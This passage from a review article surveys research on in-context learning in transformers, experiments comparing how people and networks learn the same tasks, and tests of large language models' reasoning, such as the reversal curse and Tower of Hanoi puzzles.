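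In a bursty sequence, the network can get the label from its weights or from the matching drawings in the prompt. Two tests measured these abilities separately. The test of in-context learning used characters absent from training and gave them the arbitrary labels 0 and 1, so guessing would be right half the time. In the test of in-weights learning, the network had to label a familiar character that didn't appear in the prompt.

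In-context learning became stronger as the share of bursty sequences grew and as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then, with rotated and mirrored copies, to 12,800. Neither burstiness nor a large number of characters was enough alone. Giving each character several possible labels and using more varied drawings also helped. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also links a larger number of rare classes to stronger in-context learning, in a design with only two examples per prompt. In most of these experiments, whatever strengthened in-context learning weakened in-weights learning.

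Both kinds of learning developed in the same network when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the character at rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one, and the network memorised the ten most common characters while still learning new ones from the prompt. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the details of training.

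Recurrent networks of the same size never performed above chance on the in-context test. But a recurrent network did better than transformers on Xie and colleagues' artificial corpus, so the advantage of attention depends on the task. The effect of the data may be less specific to transformers, and researchers have since run a version of this experiment with people.

### In-context learning that appears and then fades

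Some of the networks that Chan and colleagues trained shifted from in-context to in-weights learning during training. Later work, including a 2023 study by Singh and others, showed that in-context learning can disappear altogether after long training, an effect called transience. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced this effect in a transformer with two attention layers, which was small enough for them to trace what had changed.

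Their prompts had two labelled drawings and a query. To test whether the network relied on the prompt or on associations stored during training, they swapped the labels. If training had always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, the test prompt paired X with 25 and Y with 24, then asked for the label of X. In-context learning gives 25, and the stored association gives 24. Early in training the network mostly gave the label from the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences it shifted towards the stored label, and by the end it almost always gave that one.

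The network's final strategy was a hybrid rather than pure in-weights learning. Its weights stored which label belonged to a character, but it had to find that label in the prompt and copy it. If the correct label was missing from the prompt, accuracy was barely above chance. If the label was present, even next to the wrong drawing, accuracy was 98.7%, with chance at 50%.

The two strategies share parts of the network. For in-context learning, the network uses a pair of heads called an induction circuit. A first-layer head at each label copies information from the drawing just before it. A second-layer head, the induction head, then finds the label whose preceding drawing matches the query and copies that label to the output. In the hybrid strategy, the second layer does almost the same job, but the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. Singh and colleagues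 confirmed this overlap by putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network. The swap hardly changed the behaviour of versions saved after the initial phase of training.

This sharing helps explain why in-context learning develops at all, even though it is temporary. When the researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy. The slower hybrid strategy therefore supplies a second layer that in-context learning needs, and later competes with it for the first layer.

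Singh and colleagues also found a change to the data that makes in-context learning persist. The prompt normally contains a different drawing of the query character. If it contains the identical drawing instead, matching is easier and the hybrid loses its advantage. The change also preserved in-context learning in a 12-layer transformer, although even without the change, in-context learning faded much more slowly in this model and had not fully disappeared when training ended.

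### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single formula for both transience and the task threshold. The paper tests transformers on linear regression, a classification task like the ones with characters, and a version of the coin problem in which the network predicts the colour of the next ball from an urn. In all three, the transformers' behaviour was close to either the memorising or the generalising strategy across most conditions, with a fairly narrow transition between them.

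They treat training as if it were weighing the evidence for two hypotheses. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log odds in favour of the memorising strategy are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G-L_M)-\log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

where $L_M$ and $L_G$ are the average errors of the memorising and generalising strategies on the training tasks, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure their complexity. The network's prediction is then a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising one.

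The first term measures fit. It favours memorising, which has the lower error on the training tasks, and it grows as training continues. The power $1-\alpha$, which is less than 1, reflects the common finding that each further training step brings a smaller improvement. The second term penalises complexity, based on the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first. To estimate $K$, the researchers wrote a program for each strategy and compressed it together with the data it needs. The memorising program must include the whole list of tasks, so its compressed size grows with $D$.

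Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha=0.5$, the fit term is $\sqrt{N}$ and the complexity penalty is 100. After 2,500 steps, $\eta=50-100=-50$, and the network generalises. The two terms balance at 10,000 steps. Because $\eta$ is a logarithm, the weight on memorising rises abruptly, from 27% at 9,800 steps to 73% at 10,200. If a longer list of tasks doubles the penalty to 200, the change comes at 40,000 steps. In practice it comes even later, because the difference in error between the strategies also shrinks as the list gets longer.

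The formula therefore predicts that generalisation is transient for short and medium lists. For long lists, generalisation should last so long that a training run of ordinary length may end before it fades.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and did not use the transformers' weights. They repeated the comparison with different network widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression and agreed with 92% of their classifications. For the urns, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. The estimated weight on memorising also tracked how near each network was to the memorising strategy, with correlations of 0.98 or more. This result is more informative than the match on outputs, because a formula could predict outputs well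 wherever the two strategies give similar answers.

The formula predicts that networks above the threshold will eventually drift back towards memorising, unless the list of tasks is so long that the two strategies hardly differ. This conflicts with a finding by Raventós and colleagues that such networks kept moving towards ridge regression even when trained for four times as long. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. However, the latest transitions they measured didn't match the formula, because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

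The formula also explains little about how a network builds either strategy. Because it compares two finished strategies, it has no term for parts they share and doesn't explain why in-context learning was harder to learn when it was the only strategy that worked. In Marr's terms, Wurgaft and colleagues explain which solution is best given the constraints, while Singh and colleagues explain the steps and parts involved. The limitations Wurgaft and colleagues list include the restriction to two strategies, the crude measure of complexity and the focus on prompts drawn from the training tasks.

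### Outside the training mixture

In most of these experiments, the new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested tasks from outside the training families. They used the same architecture as Garg and colleagues but trained it on a mix of two families of functions.

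A network trained on a mixture of linear functions, some depending on all 20 inputs and others on only two, was about as accurate on each kind as a network trained on that kind alone. It could evidently infer from the examples which kind it was dealing with. But a network trained only on functions with two relevant inputs did badly when all 20 mattered, even though these functions are also linear.

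A network trained on straight lines and waves could fit either from a few points, but combining them was much harder. When the examples came from a weighted sum of the two, a wave along a slope, its predictions were good only if one component dominated and erratic otherwise. The network also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, although it handled moderately rare ones. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of a billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

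A Bayesian learner whose prior contains only lines and waves would also fail on their sum, because it gives the sum a probability of zero. The network still clearly failed at compositional generalisation, since it had learned both parts and could not combine them. The result also shows why "solves new tasks" needs qualification. The linear functions that Raventós and colleagues held back were new to their network, but they came from the same distribution as its training functions.

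If the coverage of the training data sets the limit, broader data should extend it. Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, trained a transformer on many small image collections from ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. In one set-up, they left one domain out of training and tested the network on it, giving it five labelled examples of each of five classes. They report that the variety improved generalisation beyond the training domains, and that the results were comparable to training on one large dataset, though not always better. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented functions, because the part of the system that turned images into vectors had already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes many animals and vehicles. The omitted domain therefore wasn't always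 new to the whole system.

### From invented data to web text

The experiments show that training data alone can make an ordinary transformer learn in context. Garg and colleagues found a regression procedure that no programmer had written, and Chan and colleagues obtained in-context learning from data that a network could also have handled by memorising. The range of tasks a transformer can learn in context depends on the training data, as does how long the ability lasts under further training.

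It is less clear whether web text has the same effect. Text is bursty and full of rare words, which makes the explanation by Chan and colleagues plausible for language models, but their evidence comes from labelled drawings. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a text corpus into tasks or count them, so we can't tell which side of a threshold a language model is on. Yadlowsky and colleagues have the same difficulty with their mixtures, because it is unclear what a sum of two language tasks would be. They also tried to train a version of their network that handled numbers as tokens, as language models do, but could not reduce its error much.

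In a talk, *A Rational Analysis of Few-Shot Learning in Transformers*, Wurgaft (2026) has begun to apply the Bayesian approach to large language models. He treats examples in the prompt and direct changes to a model's internal activity as two ways of shifting the probability that the model assigns to a hidden concept. He reports that his Bayesian model predicts how well language models learn from examples under such changes, including sudden switches in behaviour. This extends the account of how a trained model combines evidence, but it doesn't test whether a trade-off between fit and complexity during training gave the model its ability to learn. Nobody has yet found a way to measure either fit or complexity for web text.

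## People and networks trained on the same tasks

Researchers can also compare people and small transformers directly by giving people the kinds of tasks used to train the networks. Most of these experiments compare behaviour, but a few record enough detail to suggest how people and networks reach their answers.

### An invented language

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot combine known parts systematically and are therefore not plausible models of the mind. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, responded by giving the same invented language to people and to a transformer. Each instruction in the language stands for a row of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue, and three other words are functions:

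| Instruction | Output | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | red, red, red | Repeats the colour three times |
| wif blicket dax | green, red, green | Alternates the two colours |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red | Puts the second part before the first |

Functions can also combine. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, and "kiki" then puts the blue from "lug" in front.

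Twenty-five people saw 14 examples and responded to 10 new instructions while the examples stayed on the screen. They gave exactly the right row 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Many errors followed a pattern. Some people gave one circle for every word, as if "fep" were a colour, and some kept the parts in their original order when "kiki" should have reversed them.

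The transformer was small, with 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, so a word could stand for a colour in one episode and a function in the next. The network could answer only by working out the current grammar from the examples. Lake and Baroni did not train the network on the language they gave to people, and they froze its weights for the test.

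To get the network to reproduce people's mistakes too, they replaced some correct answers during training with errors of the two kinds just described, at roughly the rate people made them. The results below come from the most systematic of ten training runs.

| | People | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Exactly right, on answers longer than the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
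| One circle per word, as a share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Original order kept, as a share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from sampling the network's answers according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

The human-like errors are weak evidence of a common mechanism, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make them, and it still makes them in different proportions from people. The network also predicted people's responses no better than a conventional program did. Lake and Baroni scored each model by the log of the probability it assigned to those responses, so a score closer to zero is better. The network scored −358, a program with the correct grammar and the same error tendencies written into it scored −357, and a transformer without meta-training scored −1,265.

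A second experiment did find a difference between the network and the program. Another 29 people guessed the outputs of seven made-up instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave one circle per word, in the order of the words, with a different output for every instruction. The others were less regular. After training on some participants' guesses, the network predicted the remaining participants' guesses much better than the program did (−693 against −1,009), because it could also learn habits that the program left out.

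Meta-training also helped on standard tests of compositional generalisation. In one, SCAN, a model translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. After a single example of "jump" on its own, an ordinary transformer got 99% of new commands containing "jump" wrong, while the meta-trained one got 0.2% wrong. But the meta-trained network got every item wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in a similar test called COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the new episode as a whole resembles the training episodes, even if the test items differ from the examples within it. Yadlowsky and colleagues found much the same limit with lines and waves.

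### Whether people also meta-learn to combine

People took 23 minutes on average to complete the main experiment, and unlike the network, they had not practised on 100,000 other invented languages. A critic could therefore say that meta-training gave the network an ability that people already had, so the network would imitate human compositional skill well without explaining it. Lake and Baroni accept part of this criticism. They say that they modelled adults' skills but not how adults acquire them, and that their training procedure is not a realistic account of how children learn.

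In *Is human compositionality meta-learned?*, Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) reply that people, too, may have acquired the ability through meta-learning. Gradient descent has no built-in tendency to combine known parts, but it can produce an inner learning loop that has one. The failures of ordinary networks on tests like SCAN therefore don't show that a network-like brain would need separate machinery for symbols.

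One testable prediction of the hypothesis is that people combine parts better when they rely on fast mechanisms, such as working memory and the control functions of the prefrontal cortex, than when they learn by slow repetition. The hypothesis also predicts that this ability grows with experience. Lake and Baroni point to important changes in how children compose functions between infancy and pre-school age, although a maturing brain could produce the same changes without any meta-learning.

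This reply shows that the need for meta-training doesn't count against the network as a model of people, but not that people learned to combine parts in this way. The adults in the experiment had decades of practice with language, and evolution may have done part of what the outer loop does in meta-training. But nobody has shown that a realistic childhood includes enough of the right kind of practice.

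### Why grouping examples helps with some tasks and hurts with others

The order of examples affects how people learn categories. When a simple rule separates two categories, people learn better from grouped examples, with all of category A before category B. When no simple rule exists, they learn better from a random mixture. An earlier study of people found an advantage of 0.47 standard deviations for grouping in the first case and 0.33 for mixing in the second. Psychologists have found this pattern hard to explain with a single mechanism, and a common explanation is that people have two learning systems, one that tests rules and another that learns gradually by trial and error. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), who set out to reproduce the earlier study in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, propose that one network can produce both effects if it learns in context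 as well as in its weights.

Their items were like lines, each with one of eight lengths and one of eight angles. In the rule condition, short lines belonged to category A and long ones to category B. In the other condition, the boundary between the categories ran diagonally, so membership depended on both length and angle and was hard to describe in words.

An untrained transformer, which could learn only through its weights, did better with mixed examples in both conditions. With grouped examples, the weight changes for B overwrote what the network had learned about A, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The researchers then meta-trained a transformer on many other category tasks, all with simple rules and grouped examples. With its weights frozen, this transformer could solve new rule-based tasks from 32 examples in the prompt, and it did better when the examples were grouped. It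 struggled with diagonal boundaries.

Once this second network could also change its weights, it showed both human effects, because errors drive in-weights learning. For a network trained with log loss, the push towards the right answer is proportional to one minus the probability it already gave that answer. At 99% the push is a fiftieth of the push at 50%. If the examples are grouped and follow a rule, in-context learning gets the answers right almost immediately, so the weights barely change and the network forgets little. With a diagonal boundary, in-context learning fails and the errors cause large weight changes. Grouping the examples then causes forgetting, so mixing them works better.

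An earlier version of the paper, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* (2025), describes a second task that requires compositional generalisation. Coloured animals belong at points on a five-by-five grid where, for instance, colour determines the column and species the row. If blue elephants are in column 3 and red alligators in row 2, a blue alligator belongs at (3, 2). In the original experiment, people learned 9 of the 25 combinations and had to place the other 16. With grouped examples, 47 of 58 people generalised, compared with 36 of 60 with mixed ones. A meta-trained transformer also generalised better from grouped examples. Rotating the grid by 45 degrees removed the simple rule, and the network then did better with mixed examples. Nobody had tested people on the rotated grid, so the network's result there is a prediction about how they would perform.

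The weak point is that the researchers built the grouping advantage into the network by meta-training it only on grouped examples, and they confirmed that the advantage depended on that choice. Their tests of two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are useful because nobody had designed the models' training text to favour grouped examples. Both models still placed new colour-animal combinations well and did better after grouped examples, but they did badly on the rotated grid. The researchers didn't retrain either model, so the results show that grouping helps when there is a rule, but not that mixing helps when there is none.

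The same account predicts that what is learned easily is remembered less well. Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's attention to some of the examples, to roughly imitate overloading a person's working memory. The network made more errors and took longer to learn, but it remembered more later, when the examples were gone. Earlier experiments with people had found the same trade-off, and brain recordings from those experiments showed weaker prediction-error signals when memory load was light.

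This is a good explanation of several findings that researchers had treated separately, but it doesn't establish that the brain has one learning system. Two separate systems would show the same trade-off if success in the fast one reduced the error signal that trains the slow one.

### Varied and repeated examples

All the human data in that work came from earlier studies. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) ran new experiments on 530 people for *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. They used a task based on work with transformers like that of Chan and colleagues on the distribution of training data.

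Each person saw a picture in the middle of the screen, surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to press the right digit. The right digit was always three steps clockwise from where the central picture appeared in the ring. Nobody had told the participants the rule, but they could discover it, which is in-context learning, or memorise the digit for each picture from the feedback, which is in-weights learning.

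Training lasted 150 trials in the first experiment, and the four groups differed only in how often pictures recurred. All 150 central pictures were different in the most varied group, while one picture accounted for 139 trials in the most repetitive group. A test with new pictures then measured whether people knew the rule, and a test with familiar pictures that were missing from the ring measured memory. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

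| Test | People, varied training | Transformers, varied training | People, repetitive training | Transformers, repetitive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, on new pictures | 85.7% | Near 100% | 17.0% | About 10% |
| Memory for familiar pictures | 7.3% | Chance | 97.4% | Near 100% |

The results at these extremes aren't very surprising, because people have little chance to memorise pictures they see only once and little reason to look for a rule when they see the same picture 139 times. The more interesting result is that people and transformers switched strategy at about the same intermediate distribution, where a picture's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. A feed-forward network and a recurrent network mastered the training trials but never learned the rule in context, so the task alone doesn't force every learner to behave like this.

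Only 5 of 127 people acquired both strategies from such distributions, and the few transformers that scored above chance on both tests still scored poorly. This qualifies the finding by Chan and colleagues that the intermediate distribution supports both kinds of learning. In the newer experiments, including some with networks of up to ten layers, that distribution only led some networks to learn one way and some the other. Mixing half varied trials with half repetitive ones worked much better, with 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers learning both the rule and the pictures.

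People and transformers differed when all the trials of one kind came before the other kind. People who had the varied trials first were better at the rule than those who had the repetitive trials first, and remembered the familiar pictures just as well. In either order, transformers learned the strategy that suited the first half of training and lost it during the second half.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, which is plausible, but the networks had far more training than the people did. Each half of a person's training had 60 trials, while the standard training run for the networks had 5,000 steps of 128 sequences, or 640,000 sequences in total. This gave a strategy far more opportunity to fade. People also came to the task already able to look for rules, whereas these transformers started from random weights.

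The last experiment examined how people find the answer. Forty people took part in person, half with varied training and half with repetitive training. During the tests, the display was blurred except for a small window that they moved with the mouse. On new pictures, people with varied training moved the window over the matching picture in 84.5% of trials and over the correct digit in 82.8%, compared with 43.0% and 32.6% for the repetitive-training group. They typically found the picture first and then moved three steps round to the digit.

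The transformer used the two-head induction circuit that Singh and colleagues also found. It performs operations similar to people's, but in a different order. The transformer links all seven pictures to their digits before it searches for a match, while people search first and link only the pair they need. The shared task could explain the similarity, because almost any method of applying this rule has to find the picture and then get from it to the digit. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield themselves caution against concluding that people and transformers use the same algorithm.

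### Meta-learning and judgments about images

Meta-learning might shape how a system represents the world as well as how it learns. A person may need to treat an apple as something red, as a fruit or as something with an arbitrary role in a game. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, suggest that people's visual representations are organised as they are partly because people need to learn such new tasks quickly.

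The researchers started with four existing networks that each turn a photograph into a list of several hundred numbers. A one-layer transformer received these lists and had to learn from examples how to do thousands of tasks, such as picking out fabric items or small animals. Before applying attention, the transformer multiplied each list by a trained matrix. The researchers kept this matrix, discarded the rest of the transformer, and tested whether the transformed lists matched people better than the originals.

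In the largest comparison, 12,340 people had made 4.7 million choices about which of three images was the odd one out. The model pairs the two images with the most similar lists and chooses the third. Meta-learning improved predictions of people's choices for all four networks. It also improved predictions of how 91 people learned new categories. In a task where 82 people learned which images earned rewards, it clearly helped only two of the four networks. After meta-learning, the networks also matched brain scans of three people more closely in regions that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes.

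To test whether exposure to tasks about meaningful categories was enough to explain the networks' match with people, Demircan and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each one, so it never had to work out which task it was doing. This model matched people less well in most of the behavioural comparisons and in all of the higher visual regions, which supports the idea that learning to learn matters in itself. The content of the tasks also mattered, since meta-training on textures and object parts gave a poorer match to behaviour.

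Demircan and colleagues didn't train on any human judgments. But they built their tasks from features inside CLIP, a network trained on images paired with human-written captions, so the tasks may already reflect human categories. The comparison model had the same advantage, so this can't explain why meta-learning did better. It's still unclear whether meta-learning would produce human-like representations from data less shaped by people.

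### Centaur: a model fitted to human choices

Researchers can also train a network directly on what people do. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and others did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). To make their model, Centaur, they took the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which record more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well when some tasks were changed, such as when a decision problem about spaceships was rewritten to be about magic carpets.

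Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that accurate predictions don't show Centaur works as a mind does. They reported that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people typically manage about seven. A model without such a limit could still predict choices well in experiments where memory limits play little part. The objection resembles Guest and Martin's argument that a good fit is necessary but not sufficient.

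The original paper's partial answer is that an accurate predictor can help researchers find explanations even if it isn't itself an explanation. The team looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple decision model predicted badly, which meant there was a pattern the simple model had missed. They then revised the simple model to explain that pattern, until it predicted about as well as Centaur while remaining easy to interpret.

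This role is more modest than that of a theory of cognition, and it seems the right one. Demircan and colleagues, who include Binz and Schulz, make the related point that, in vision, training on human data can bring a network's representations closer to people's but can't explain why people's representations take that form without such training. A model can explain a human tendency only if it produces the tendency from something other than examples of it. By that standard, neither Centaur's accuracy nor the human-like errors that Lake and Baroni put into their training data explain much.

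## Reasoning tests of large language models: where generalisation holds and fails

Researchers give large language models unfamiliar problems to test whether the models have learned a rule or only seen similar problems in training. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers reported several striking failures. Models have since improved a great deal, and some of the failures had causes other than poor reasoning.

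### Facts learned in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't do this with facts from their training. The researchers made up celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, so the facts went into the model's weights.

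When the training sentences put the description before the name, GPT-3 correctly answered 96.7% of questions that kept that order and 0.1% of those that reversed it. When the name came first, the figures were 50.0% and 0.0%, and GPT-3, given a description, assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, and neither did adding facts about other celebrities in both orders.

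GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It correctly named a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the famous child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text.

Next-word training explains much of the reversal curse. Training on a sentence that gives a name and then a description makes the description more probable after the name, but nothing in the calculation makes the name more probable after the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the effect partly to the training objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even training on trillions of words doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare. They trained models on text forwards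 and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed text, and these models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues call the failure to reverse facts learned in training a failure of meta-learning. Ordinary text often states a fact in both orders, so after training on one order, a good meta-learner would assign a higher probability to the other. Training (the outer loop) has produced in-context learning (the inner loop) that can reverse facts, but training still stores them in one direction, however much text the model has already read.

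The limit probably still applies in late 2026 to facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data, since next-word prediction remains the basis of training. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) revisits the problem. A model that reasons at length could sometimes overcome the limit, for example by listing well-known actors and recalling each one's mother until it finds a match.

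### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, generalised better when they fine-tuned it on a set of documents or when they put the same documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt held a random eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with longer prompts.

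| Material | Size | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities | 3,600 examples | Pick the name that fits a description, from four options | Near zero after fine-tuning, nearly perfect from the prompt |
| Comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 100 comparisons, each repeated 10 times | Decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
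| Syllogisms with nonsense words | 69 examples | Pick the valid conclusion from six | Above chance after fine-tuning, much better from the prompt |
| An invented hierarchy of 110 categories | 2,200 documents | Reversals, syllogisms and facts about barely described categories | Prompt better overall, but by very little on the last type |

The near-zero score in the first row understates the fine-tuned model's knowledge. Guessing would give 25%, but fine-tuning had made the model always favour names that came last in its training sentences, regardless of the description, and those names were wrong.

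In the invented hierarchy, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on "eagles have wings", which gives it another way to connect eagles with birds. The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents gave only the parent. For example, a model given only the fact that gruds are abmes has to infer their other properties from the properties of abmes. Including the documents in the prompt hardly helped with these questions.

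The flexibility of in-context learning depends on the size of the model and on how familiar the material is. A smaller version of the model did worse on syllogisms when it learned from the prompt than when it was fine-tuned. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the large model's accuracy from the prompt fell considerably.

The researchers also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They put the documents in the model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of them, and then fine-tuned it on this text as well as the documents. This often worked better than only giving the model the documents in its prompt. The added text contained no new information, but the fine-tuned model could use the information in more ways once it was spelled out.

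Lampinen and colleagues used only Gemini models and left newer reasoning models to future work, so the size of the gap in current models is uncertain.

### New numbers, irrelevant details and old habits

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a widely used test, into templates in which the names and numbers could vary. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and fell when the numbers changed. The solution steps were the same in every version, so a model that had understood the problem should have solved every version.

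A second change added a detail that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five. Details like this cut accuracy by up to 65%. Subtracting is a reasonable habit, because the numbers in school problems are nearly always there to be used, but a reader who pictured the kiwis would still count the small ones.

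In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter varied the style and wording of prompts, the number of examples and how far the test items differed from those examples. When the prompt contained many examples, its wording and the choice of model mattered less. Differences between the examples and the test items still mattered, especially when the prompt called for a chain of thought. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but that its ability to generalise to unseen tasks is limited.

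Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found mixed results. Models could learn new tasks from the prompt, and their predictions almost always depended on the labels in the examples, but they had difficulty overcoming preferences from their training. For instance, a prompt that labels friendly reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive" contradicts how those words are used in the training text.

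School arithmetic is no longer a good measure of what the best models can do. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. This makes it implausible that the model depends on memorised school problems. Irrelevant details may still cause errors, though, since a system can solve hard problems and still make mistakes on easy ones. Altered questions like those in *GSM-Symbolic* remain the right test for that.

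### Puzzles with hundreds of steps

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models with standard ones. Reasoning models are trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and leads the models to write long chains of thought. The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

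On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as or better than the reasoning models and generated less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Accuracy still collapsed when the prompt included the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps rather than finding the method.

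A collapse like this does not require a sudden failure of understanding. The shortest solution for $N$ disks has $2^N-1$ moves, and a single wrong move spoils it. If a system gets each move right with probability $p$, its chance of a perfect solution is

$$p^{\,2^N-1}$$

If each move in the Tower of Hanoi is correct with independent probability $p=0.999$, the chance of completing the shortest solution without error is 88% for 7 disks, 36% for 10 and under 2% for 12. Accuracy on whole solutions therefore can't distinguish a system that lacks the rule from one that applies it almost perfectly but slips occasionally, as a person working without notes would.

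*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes three further objections. First, the full list of moves may exceed the amount of text a model can produce. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules with a boat for three. The scoring still counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Third, the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but little search. When the commenters asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, models usually wrote a correct one.

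The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The program is less convincing evidence of reasoning, because it appears in many textbooks and a model could have recalled it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), partly supports both sides. Reasoning models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable cases. But they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time, so the output limit was not the only cause of failure.

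This leaves a real weakness in the models of 2025, but a narrower one than the original title implied. Newer models can complete long games they have not seen before, so the best of them no longer show a general collapse at this length.

### Chains of thought on unfamiliar problems

Researchers rarely know which problems are unlike a large model's training data. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this difficulty by training small language models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and another rotates the positions of the letters. For example, shifting LAMP by 13 places gives YNZC, and then moving the first letter to the end gives NZCY. The models learned to write out the intermediate string before the answer.

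The models did well on new strings of the kind they were trained on. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test required new combinations of operations, strings or chains of a different length, or a changed prompt format. The models still wrote fluent steps, but these could be inconsistent with the final answer. A little further training on the new kind of problem restored accuracy, which indicates that the models had learned patterns in their data rather than a general method of working through operations.

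The result matches what Yadlowsky and colleagues found with lines and waves, and it shows that plausible written steps are not evidence of a general procedure. But training on a few letter operations does little to favour a general procedure. Lake and Baroni's network, which was trained on 100,000 different grammars, could combine functions in new ways. We therefore can't use the experiment to predict how a large model will do on an unfamiliar problem unless we know how varied its training was.

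### New games without instructions

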